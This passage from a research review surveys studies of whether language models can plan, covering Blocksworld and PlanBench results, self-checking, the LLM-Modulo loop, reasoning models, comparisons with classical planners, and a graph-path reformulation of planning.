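Slips could still explain part of the decline. A 20-block tower takes 38 actions, and a model that got each one right 98% of the time would finish fewer than half of such towers. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* argues against this explanation with an arithmetic test. GPT-4 Turbo and four other models correctly answered all 118 single-digit sums that the test could require, but GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy collapsed on long expressions of those sums, so the sums themselves were not the difficulty. However, a long expression also requires the model to find the right sum and carry each result forward,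 and it could slip at either step.

Other studies suggest that models lose track of where the blocks are. *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) gave models a start state and a list of actions and asked for the resulting state. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 Turbo was right 68% of the time. It also picked the one legal action out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Across the seven models and five domains tested, the success rate at describing the resulting state fell by about 80% as the list grew from one action to seven.

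Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, designed a prompt to address this weakness. Its examples show a search, including wrong turns and backtracking, and periodically restate the full arrangement of the blocks. With this prompt and no outside checker, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 35% with ordinary chain-of-thought examples and 45% with an earlier version of the search prompt that did not restate the arrangement. Claude also solved 82%, and the largest Llama 3.1 model solved 77%, but the smallest solved only 5%.

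The 82% is slightly above the human figure of 78%, but the human study is too small for the difference to mean much. Sel and colleagues built the examples by splicing together random pieces of four failed attempts and ending with steps from a successful one. On three other tasks, examples built from random pieces worked about as well as examples of exploration guided by human intuition, so most of the gain in Blocksworld probably came from restating the arrangement of the blocks.

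The result shows that GPT-4 could produce valid plans without a checker once the prompt helped it keep track of the blocks. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can search, because although its answers look like a search, it can't learn from random wandering which move to try next. The planning tests also cover only ordinary Blocksworld and Logistics, so they don't show that the method would work in a renamed domain.

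Fine-tuned models have trouble with larger problems as well. The Gemini model that scored 96% on problems with three to seven blocks scored 82% on problems with eight or nine. On problems with 8 to 20 blocks it scored 34%, while a copy trained on problems of that size scored 67%. Bohnet and colleagues count this as evidence of generalisation, and the model did solve about a third of the larger problems. But the unstack-and-rebuild recipe would have solved them all, so the model had not learned to apply that recipe reliably to problems of every size.

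### Checking their own plans

Checking a plan is a simple procedure, so many researchers expected that a model that plans badly could at least notice its mistakes and try again. Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to expect this of a system that works by retrieval, because such a system does not run the checking procedure, however simple it is.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could improve its plans by critiquing them, using 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether the plan was valid and what was wrong with it. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, it tried again with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The final plan was valid for 55 problems, compared with 40 when GPT-4 had a single attempt and 88 when VAL checked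 the plans instead of GPT-4.

Self-criticism therefore helped somewhat, but GPT-4 was poor at telling valid plans from invalid ones. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Its verdicts were right 61% of the time, compared with 55% if it had accepted every plan.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the test to the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, and to graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In nearly every domain, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than when it answered once, partly because it rejected correct answers and then replaced them.

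The later Google DeepMind study reached a different result by giving more precise instructions. For each action, the prompt told the model to look up the preconditions, check whether they held and write down the state that followed. This is the procedure a validator follows. The table compares the two studies on ordinary Blocksworld with three to five blocks:

| Who checks the plans | GPT-4, 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, October 2024 |
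|---|---|---|
| nobody (single attempt) | 40% | 49.8% |
| the model | 55% | 85.5% |
| the model, by majority vote of five checks | | 89.3% |
| VAL | 88% | 91.5% |

The two columns differ in model, prompt and number of examples, so the table alone doesn't show why the second model checked better. To find out, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of their instructions one after another. On a harder set of 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, the model solved about 56% at the first attempt and 79.5% after checking itself with the full instructions. The score after checking fell to 74.4% without the domain description, to 64% when the three-step procedure was also removed, and then to 57.5% without the instruction to verify each action. A vague request to check the plan barely improved on the first attempt, much as with GPT-4.

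The method also raised GPT-4o's score from 43% to 64% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%, though a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld. The premise that models cannot check their own plans was therefore true of GPT-4 with the prompts of 2023, but not of better models with better instructions. In most of the remaining errors, the model still accepted an invalid plan.

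Checking helped less on Mystery Blocksworld, where it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 22.3% to 37.8%. Using VAL instead of the model to check plans gave 37.3%, so a perfect checker would not have improved the result. The model could recognise its bad plans but rarely wrote good ones, which suggests that its main difficulty in this renamed domain was producing correct plans.

### Whether the failures show retrieval

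Kambhampati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect failure. A language model spends the same amount of time on each token it writes, so if it has to answer yes or no at once, it spends no longer on a hard problem than on an easy one. Yet some logic problems can take a program arbitrarily long to settle. The researchers conclude that the model cannot be reasoning in any principled way.

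This objection is sound when a model answers immediately. It is weaker when the model writes out its working first, because generating a thousand tokens takes about a thousand times as much computation as generating one. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that prompting for intermediate steps, or training on them, changes the original question. It does, but someone who wants to know whether a model can plan has no obvious reason to rule out written working.

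The retrieval account fits much of the evidence. It explains why scores depended on familiar words and why GPT-4's plans were often nearly right. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that repairs flawed plans. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, 15.8 starting from nothing and 20.1 starting from random plans. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans saved no steps compared with starting from nothing.

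But near misses would also come from a model that had learned a rough method for Blocksworld and kept losing track of where the blocks were. This second account better explains why restating the arrangement or checking each action helped so much, since neither gives the model new plans to retrieve. It explains the Mystery results less well, unless the method was tied to the original words. The experiments do not rule out either account, and both may be partly right. On either account, the models of this period were not searching systematically through possible plans.

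Results from one set of models may not apply to the next. Kambhampati and colleagues say that the choice of model makes little difference, and they retested each major release to confirm this. Yet their own scores on ordinary Blocksworld rose from 1% for GPT-3 to 59% for Claude 3 Opus within a few years, while only the Mystery scores stayed near zero. Repeated failures support the claim that language models in general cannot plan only if there is reason to think later models share the same limit. The argument from constant time per token was meant to provide that reason, but it applied much less directly to OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024 and wrote long reasoning before it answered.

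### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues do not conclude that language models are useless for planning. They propose that a model should suggest plans and that other programs should judge them, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Some check that it is correct, and for a PDDL problem VAL can do this. Others judge matters such as style, and these may themselves be language models.
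3. If every critic of correctness accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The model can also translate a plan into the format each critic needs and draft the domain description for an expert to correct. People help set up the domain and clarify the problem, but they stay out of the loop so that they do not end up doing the planning for the model, as Clever Hans's questioners did the arithmetic for the horse.

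The system never returns an invalid plan if the domain description is correct. But it may fail to return any plan, because it depends on the model eventually generating a correct one.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 generated plans and VAL gave feedback on them for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 produced valid plans for 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems (82%), 35 of 50 Logistics problems (70%) and 5 of 50 Mystery problems (10%). When it succeeded in Blocksworld, it needed fewer than four rounds of feedback on average.

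Kambhampati and colleagues present the 82% as GPT-4's improved performance on Blocksworld, but GPT-4 had already failed all 50 of those problems. Including the 34% of problems it solved at the first attempt gives about 88% overall, which matches the result with VAL in the self-critique study. Sel and colleagues list LLM-Modulo with GPT-4 at 82%, level with their own prompt, but that is the same figure as the one for previously failed problems. If all problems were counted, LLM-Modulo would probably be a few points ahead, although it used about three times as many tokens per problem.

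Much of the improvement came from giving the model several guesses and using a reliable program to pick out a good one, rather than from detailed criticism. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when VAL also identified the first error. Stechly and colleagues kept most of the gains by repeating the original prompt, without feedback, until a checker accepted the answer.

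This kind of guessing works only if the model produces good plans fairly often. GPT-4's guesses were good enough in ordinary Blocksworld but rarely in Mystery Blocksworld, where 15 rounds of accurate feedback helped it solve only one in ten of the problems it had failed. Hirsch and colleagues proposed SimPlan, which relies less on the language model. A conventional program tracks the state, lists the legal actions and runs the search, while a small language model only ranks the actions.

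Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a classical planner is far more efficient than LLM-Modulo on problems the planner can solve. They intend their system for problems that nobody has fully written down in a formal language. One example is a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had a success rate of at most 0.7%. Using automated critics for up to ten rounds raised the rate about sixfold, but more than nine in ten trips remained unsolved.

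## What later models did on the same tests

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two early versions of its o1 model. OpenAI had trained both to write a long chain of reasoning before they answered. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. Within about a week, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for both models on PlanBench. The paper calls this new kind of system a large reasoning model, or LRM.

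### o1 on PlanBench

The models received the 600 problems with three to five blocks, without a solved example:

| Version of Blocksworld | Best earlier model | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 62.6% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery, with misleading words | 0.8% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| renamed with random strings | 0% | not tested | 37.3% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview missed 13 problems. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 317, compared with one for GPT-4. Adding a solved example to the prompt lowered that number to 247.

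Valmeekam and colleagues used new random strings that o1 could not have seen in training, because the misleading words of Mystery Blocksworld had been public for more than a year and might have been in its training data. The lower score on the random strings may reflect this contamination. But GPT-4 had also done worse with random strings than with misleading words, and the new prompt was laid out differently, so the drop doesn't establish that contamination was the cause.

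Longer problems were much harder. On 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions, o1-preview solved 26, or 23.6%. Most of those needed fewer than 28 actions. A constant error rate per action would not produce so steep a fall, because a model that scores 97.8% on the short problems must get at least about 99% of its actions right, and at that rate it would still complete most 40-action plans. Factors other than length may also have lowered the score. The printed prompt for the longer problems is in PDDL instead of English, and earlier models had done worse in PDDL. The amount of hidden reasoning also levelled off as problems got harder, which led the testers to suspect that OpenAI had capped it.

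A printed example shows how one of the longer plans went wrong. The task is to rearrange a tower of six blocks into a different tower. After removing the top two blocks, D and B, o1-preview stacks B on C, although E is still on C. It then puts D on B. The rest of the plan proceeds as though B and D were both on the table. If B had gone onto the table and D had stayed there, the remaining steps would have completed a valid 20-action plan.

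o1-preview was also poor at recognising impossible goals. The testers altered 100 problems so that no plan could solve them, for instance by requiring C to be on D and D to be on C. It correctly called 27 of them unsolvable, gave an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. With random strings it identified only 16% of the impossible problems, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible, rightly or wrongly. Some of o1-preview's wrong answers came with odd justifications. In one, it argued that a goal condition counted as met because it had been true earlier in the plan.

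Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o1 experiments cost $1,897.55 in total. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem and 111 seconds on a random-string one. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in all three sets, averaging about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

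Valmeekam and colleagues had described earlier language models as approximate retrievers, but they now wrote that o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner. They called its gain on the original test set a "quantum improvement", but concluded that the gains were neither general nor robust and that o1 offered no guarantee that a plan was correct. Their earlier case had relied heavily on the near-zero Mystery scores, and o1-preview solved half of those problems.

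### Apple's blocks puzzle

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) made the next prominent claim of failure, reporting that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once a puzzle passes a certain size. The researchers, all at Apple, used four puzzles: the Towers of Hanoi, a river crossing, a game of jumping checkers and a blocks puzzle. They tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, and compared two of these with versions that did not reason at length.

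Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well within their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far the models' reasoning can scale.

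Unlike PlanBench's version, this blocks puzzle has only three places to put a stack, so the model cannot spread all the blocks out on the table and then build the goal stack. The blocks start in two equal stacks and must end up in one stack that alternates between blocks from each. With four blocks, A and B form the left stack and C and D the right, and the goal from bottom to top is D, B, C, A.

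A different recipe works. It moves the left stack onto the right one, block by block, then moves the same blocks to the empty place, which restores their original order. Finally, it takes the top block of each stack in turn, starting with the right one, and builds the goal on the left. This takes twice as many moves as there are blocks, or 8 moves for four blocks and 60 for thirty. Again, a model could use this recipe to solve every size without search.

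Accuracy nevertheless fell to about zero at around 30 blocks, and DeepSeek-R1 solved only 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks. When the researchers set its temperature to zero, removing the randomness from its word choices, its accuracy collapsed at four blocks, so that randomness was not the main cause of its failures.

### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, raised three objections.

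The best-known objection concerns output length. At roughly ten tokens per move, a list of moves for the Towers of Hanoi with 13 discs would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens. Most models failed before nine discs, well short of that limit, but Lawsen argued that they were choosing to cut long lists short. When asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models did very well in a small number of trials.

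Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move comes too early for output limits to explain it. With eight discs, which take 255 moves, it typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight discs, so output limits were at most part of the problem.

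The objection about the river crossing was correct for the larger puzzles, which have no solution when there are more than five pairs of people and the boat holds three. The Apple team had marked models as failing these puzzles. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. The Apple team dropped the impossible cases from a revised version of its paper and pointed out that the models it tested had mostly failed from three pairs onward.

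Neither objection applies to the blocks result, because a list of 60 moves takes about 600 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate and every blocks puzzle has a solution. The remaining objection does apply. The original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, although the checker accepted any valid one. Finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is generally much harder than finding a valid one, so following the prompt may have lowered accuracy somewhat. But models searching hard for the shortest plan should have written more as the puzzles grew, and in most of the experiments they wrote less near the point where accuracy collapsed.

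The blocks result holds up fairly well against the criticism as a finding about models from early 2025, but it doesn't show that this kind of network can't learn such puzzles. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny language model (60 million parameters) on optimal solutions to versions of the same four puzzles. It solved 97% of new blocks puzzles with up to seven blocks and 81% of those with eight to ten, but almost none of the other three kinds. They point out that a legal blocks move depends only on the tops of the stacks, and that solutions lengthen slowly as blocks are added. Blocks was the easiest of the four puzzles to learn, yet general-purpose models still failed it at larger sizes.

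### Language models against classical planners

The strongest evidence that this has changed comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, revised in May 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have memorised the solutions. The problems were also far larger than PlanBench's. Those in Blocksworld had between 5 and 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 actions.

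Each model read the domain and the problem in PDDL, along with two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of things to get right. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted. For comparison, three classical planners each had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor: LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The researchers also made an obfuscated version of every problem by replacing all the names with random strings. The table shows how many problems each system solved:

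| System | All domains (of 360) | All domains, obfuscated | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
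| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 26 | 26 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners. Its lead of 11 over Scorpion Maidu is small for a single attempt per problem, and chance clearly plays some part in these scores, since Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems with scrambled names than with ordinary ones. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would have solved 253 problems. Still, a general-purpose language model had matched prize-winning planners on problems of the kind used in their own competition, where GPT-3.5 had solved none.

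On Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro can use knowledge about blocks that the planners lack, and its written reasoning shows that it often follows the unstack-and-rebuild recipe. A program that did the same would have solved all 45 problems almost instantly. Gemini's score is therefore better evidence that it can carry out a long procedure with few mistakes, which earlier models could not do, than that it can find plans by searching.

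### Whether the disguise works

In its reasoning on the obfuscated problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure, despite the random names. For example, it identified one domain's rules as describing pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four domains. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to similar problems in training may have helped in the domains it recognised.

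| Domain | Recognised in disguise? | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | no | 44 | 40 | 23 |
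| Miconic (running a lift) | no | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | no | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | no | 45 | 44 | 30 |

Obfuscation lowered Gemini's score by seven problems in total across the domains it recognised and by seven across those it didn't. If its success on the obfuscated problems depended on recognising the domain, the second drop should have been much larger. In the unrecognised domains, it solved 134 obfuscated problems, slightly more than Scorpion Maidu's 129. This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan from rules it has just been given, without first matching them to a familiar domain.

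When Gemini 3.1 Pro recognises the domain, it works out for itself how to translate the Mystery terms back into blocks and hands, then uses that translation. GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the problems even when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the full translation.

Names still affect performance, though less for newer models. Obfuscating them cut the number of problems solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote considerably more working on the obfuscated problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of the added difficulty led to more computation instead of failure.

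The planners usually finished within seconds on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes on specialised chips to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. The test accepted plans of any length, and the researchers say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

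### PlanBench near its ceiling

PlanBench's own problems are now too easy to tell the best models apart. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested models on four of its problem sets, first alone and then as part of a system in which the model writes the problem in PDDL and a classical planner solves it. They ran 50 problems from each set three times:

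| Problem set | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Logistics | 96.8% | 49.3% | 100% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 97.5% | 7.3% | 100% |
| Depots (lorries and stacked crates) | 99.2% | 21.3% | 90.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro, scores close to the maximum on these tests. The earlier o1-preview scored 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld.

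GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on the same four sets, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same company, averaged 76.6%. It seems unlikely that the newer model is so much worse at planning. GPT-5.4 may have answered with little reasoning, in which case its scores would resemble those of models from before o1. Its results with a planner show that it could interpret the problems well enough to write them down correctly.

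The grading is also uncertain, because the researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan matched a reference answer instead of checking the plans with VAL. When they repeated the judging on the same GPT-5.4 plans, the scores on these four sets shifted by 6 to 10 points. An error of that size could mean that Gemini 3 Flash's true scores are a little lower than reported, but they would still be far above the 2024 results.

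The best models now score near the maximum on this benchmark. It can still identify a weak model or a poor setting, but its main Blocksworld problems are too small to show how far the best models' planning extends. The problems have also been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. New problems with hundreds of blocks avoid both difficulties.

### Where later studies still find failures

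Several studies from 2025 and 2026 reach more pessimistic conclusions. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced the box-pushing game Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other, and a single box between them. The player only has to keep moving in one direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B all became unreliable when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

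In the corridor, a model only has to decide how many steps to take, and a count that is off by one makes the whole answer wrong. Monti and colleagues trace most of the failures to miscounting. When they let GPT-5-mini hand the problem to a classical planner, it improved only modestly, because it still had to count the squares to describe the corridor. The test shows a real weakness that could spoil a long plan, but it is weak evidence of how well models choose between actions.

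The weakness also varies between models. La Malfa and colleagues looked at the longest corridors, which have 90 to 100 squares. GPT-5-mini's success rate on these was about 13% in the original study. GPT-5 reached 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%.

The 8-puzzle is a better test of looking ahead. The player slides eight numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three grid with one gap, and placing one tile often disturbs another. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to four models. GPT-5-Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, did best, solving 30% on its first attempt when the prompt demonstrated a simple search and about 8% when the prompt gave only the rules. GPT-5-mini solved at most about 8% with any prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

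The researchers then tracked the tiles for the models. At each turn they showed the model the current position and the legal moves, and asked it to choose one. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves. The researchers conclude that the models are weak at working towards a goal even when they are given the legal moves.

That conclusion may be too strong. The model had to choose from scratch at every turn and was told only its previous move, so it could not follow an earlier plan or notice that it was repeating positions. GPT-5-Thinking had solved almost a third of the puzzles when asked for a full solution at once. If it had worked out a full solution at each turn and returned the first step, it should have solved at least some of them one move at a time. More likely, it thought only about the next move because that was all it was asked for.

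The first-attempt scores are harder to dismiss. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one 8-puzzle out of 50, yet it solved 161 of the 360 competition problems, many of which need far longer plans. This may be because repeating a routine works well in several of the competition domains, including Blocksworld, while the 8-puzzle requires comparing more alternatives. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how newer ones would do.

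*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested renaming again, this time replacing the names in Blocksworld problems gradually. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40% when every name was new. The model never refused to answer, but it made more illegal moves and formatting errors. The study limited the model's answers to 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of what Gemini 3.1 Pro can use on an obfuscated problem. The result confirms that familiar words help when a model has little room to reason, but it is weak evidence about models that can reason at length.

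### The earlier premises revisited

Kambhampati and colleagues rested their 2024 argument on four findings, and the later results affect each of them differently.

The earlier claim that models fail on most new planning problems, even simple ones, no longer holds for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two thirds of 360 new problems, many of them difficult for classical planners too. Models still fail on some larger problems and some small puzzles, such as the 8-puzzle, or at least the models of 2025 did.

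Renaming still lowers scores, but much less for the newest models. GPT-4 lost nearly all the problems it had solved when the names changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of 245. The large drop was the strongest evidence that models only retrieve plans, and the smaller one counts against applying that view to the newest models.

The later studies provide less evidence about whether models can learn a general method from worked examples. None of them repeated the tower-building test in which GPT-4 failed to extend a method to taller towers. The Apple team gave models a complete algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The models in the competition test, however, needed no examples from the domain. Models may still have difficulty learning a general method from examples, but this no longer prevents the best ones from planning in a domain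 they know only from its rules.

The claim that models cannot reliably check their own plans is still partly true. Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, and the results suggest that they do it far better than GPT-4 did. But they still return invalid plans, and o1-preview wrote full plans for most of the impossible goals it was given. A sound classical planner returns only plans that are valid under the rules it was given, while a language model's plan needs to be checked by a program such as VAL to provide the same assurance.

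The theoretical argument from constant time per token has also weakened, because Gemini 3.1 Pro writes more tokens when obfuscation makes a problem harder. Corrêa and colleagues found that those tokens contain a mix of general problem-solving and domain-specific methods, such as the unstack-and-rebuild recipe.

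## The case for treating planning as path-finding in a graph

Benchmark scores measure how often a model produces a valid plan, but they reveal little about how it does so. The argument over retrieval was hard to settle partly because nobody could inspect what GPT-4 had stored about blocks. Since 2024, a group of researchers centred on Microsoft Research Asia has instead trained very small language models on planning problems whose whole structure fits in a table, then examined what the models learned. They treat the planning problem as a graph and a plan as a path through it.

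### The state graph

The state graph of a planning problem has a node for every possible state and an edge for every legal move from one state to another. People have long viewed planning this way. *Discrete Planning*, a chapter of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning algorithms, defines a problem by its states, the actions available in each, a function that gives the next state, a start state and a set of goal states. The chapter notes that a directed graph is often a convenient way to represent such a problem. Lecture notes from Oregon State University describe planning as "just finding a path in a graph."

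According to the same notes, planners don't simply use standard path-finding algorithms because the graphs are exponentially large. Nau writes in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting* that if a domain is small enough, one can name every state and store the result of every action in a lookup table. Larger domains need a language for describing states, such as PDDL.

Classical planners therefore almost never have the complete graph they are searching, which is defined only implicitly by the rules. Kvarnström (2018), in *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search*, stresses that the planner is not given a finished graph. It begins at the start state, uses the action definitions to work out the neighbouring states, and continues from those, with the aim of reaching a goal before it has built much of the graph.

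### One token for every arrangement

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, went back to the small case, where one can name every state. They gave each node of a graph its own token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. A training example is a single line of tokens that gives the start node, the target node and then a complete path between them. If the path from s to t passes through a and b, the line reads

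s t s a b t

followed by a marker for the end of the line. In a test the model receives only "s t" and has to write the rest. Its answer is correct if it has the right format, every node on the path has an edge to the next one, and the path ends at t. The path need not be the shortest.

The vocabulary has only the node tokens and the end marker, and no words for blocks, colours or actions. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, but the researchers train them from scratch only on paths. Most of the models in the Blocksworld experiment have a single layer.

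Two later studies use the same format. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, train models to predict several nodes ahead. All three studies mostly use randomly generated graphs, then add experiments on one established planning domain, Blocksworld with four blocks.

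### The four-block graph

In this version of Blocksworld, a node is a complete arrangement of the blocks with nothing in the hand. An edge is one move, in which the hand lifts a block and sets it down somewhere else. Arrangements differ only in which block rests on which, not in where the towers stand on the table.

The number of moves available depends on the towers. Suppose there are k towers, of which j are single blocks. The top block of each tower can go onto any of the other k − 1 towers, and the top block of each tower with more than one block can also go onto the table. This gives

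k(k − 1) + (k − j)

moves. Applying the formula to the five kinds of arrangement gives these counts:

| Arrangement | How many | Moves from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tower of four | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| a tower of three and a single block | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| two towers of two | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| a tower of two and two single blocks | 12 | 7 | 84 |
| four single blocks | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| all arrangements | 73 | | 240 |

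The hand can reverse every move, so the total of 240 counts each edge twice, and the graph has 120 undirected edges. *ALPINE* describes the graph as directed and the 2025 study of reinforcement learning describes it as undirected, but for Blocksworld the two descriptions are equivalent.

The node with all four blocks on the table is the hub of the graph, with 12 neighbours. Each of the 24 single towers has exactly one neighbour, because only the top block can move and it can only go to the table. A path that never visits the same node twice can therefore start or finish at a single tower but cannot pass through one, which limits what a model can learn about these nodes from such paths.

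Every arrangement is at most three moves from the hub, so no two nodes are more than six moves apart. Going from a tower stacked 1, 2, 3, 4 from the bottom up to one stacked 2, 1, 3, 4 takes all six, because blocks 3 and 4 each have to move twice and blocks 1 and 2 once. The unstack-and-rebuild recipe always goes through the hub.

With n blocks, one can count the nodes by lining the blocks up in a row, which gives n! possible orders, and cutting the row into k towers by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. The order of the towers doesn't matter, so each arrangement appears k! times. The number of nodes is therefore

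Σ (n!/k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), for k from 1 to n,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps. For three, four and five blocks, the sizes in *PlanBench*'s main Blocksworld set, this gives 13, 73 and 501 nodes. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the values up to 18 blocks. Ten blocks already have 58,941,091 arrangements, and 18 have about 5.9 × 10¹⁷.

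### The orange-on-red problem as a path

The *PlanBench* problem that asks for orange on red has four blocks, so it fits on this graph. At the start, red is on blue and yellow is on orange. Five nodes matter here, and the letters are only labels:

| Node | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| P | red on blue; yellow on orange |
| Q | red on blue; orange and yellow on the table |
| T | orange on red on blue; yellow on the table |
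| U | all four blocks on the table |
| V | orange on red; blue and yellow on the table |

The four-action reference plan puts yellow on the table and then orange on red, which is the path P, Q, T. As a training example, it would be "P T P Q T".

GPT-4's six-action plan also moved red to the table, so it follows the path P, Q, U, V. *PlanBench* accepted the plan because orange is on red in both T and V. In the graph task, the plan would be wrong if the target were T, because it ends at V.

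### The argument for the reformulation

The three studies give several reasons for studying planning in this form. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. A valid plan is a path in the state graph.
2. Many other tasks have the same form, including calling software tools and proving theorems.
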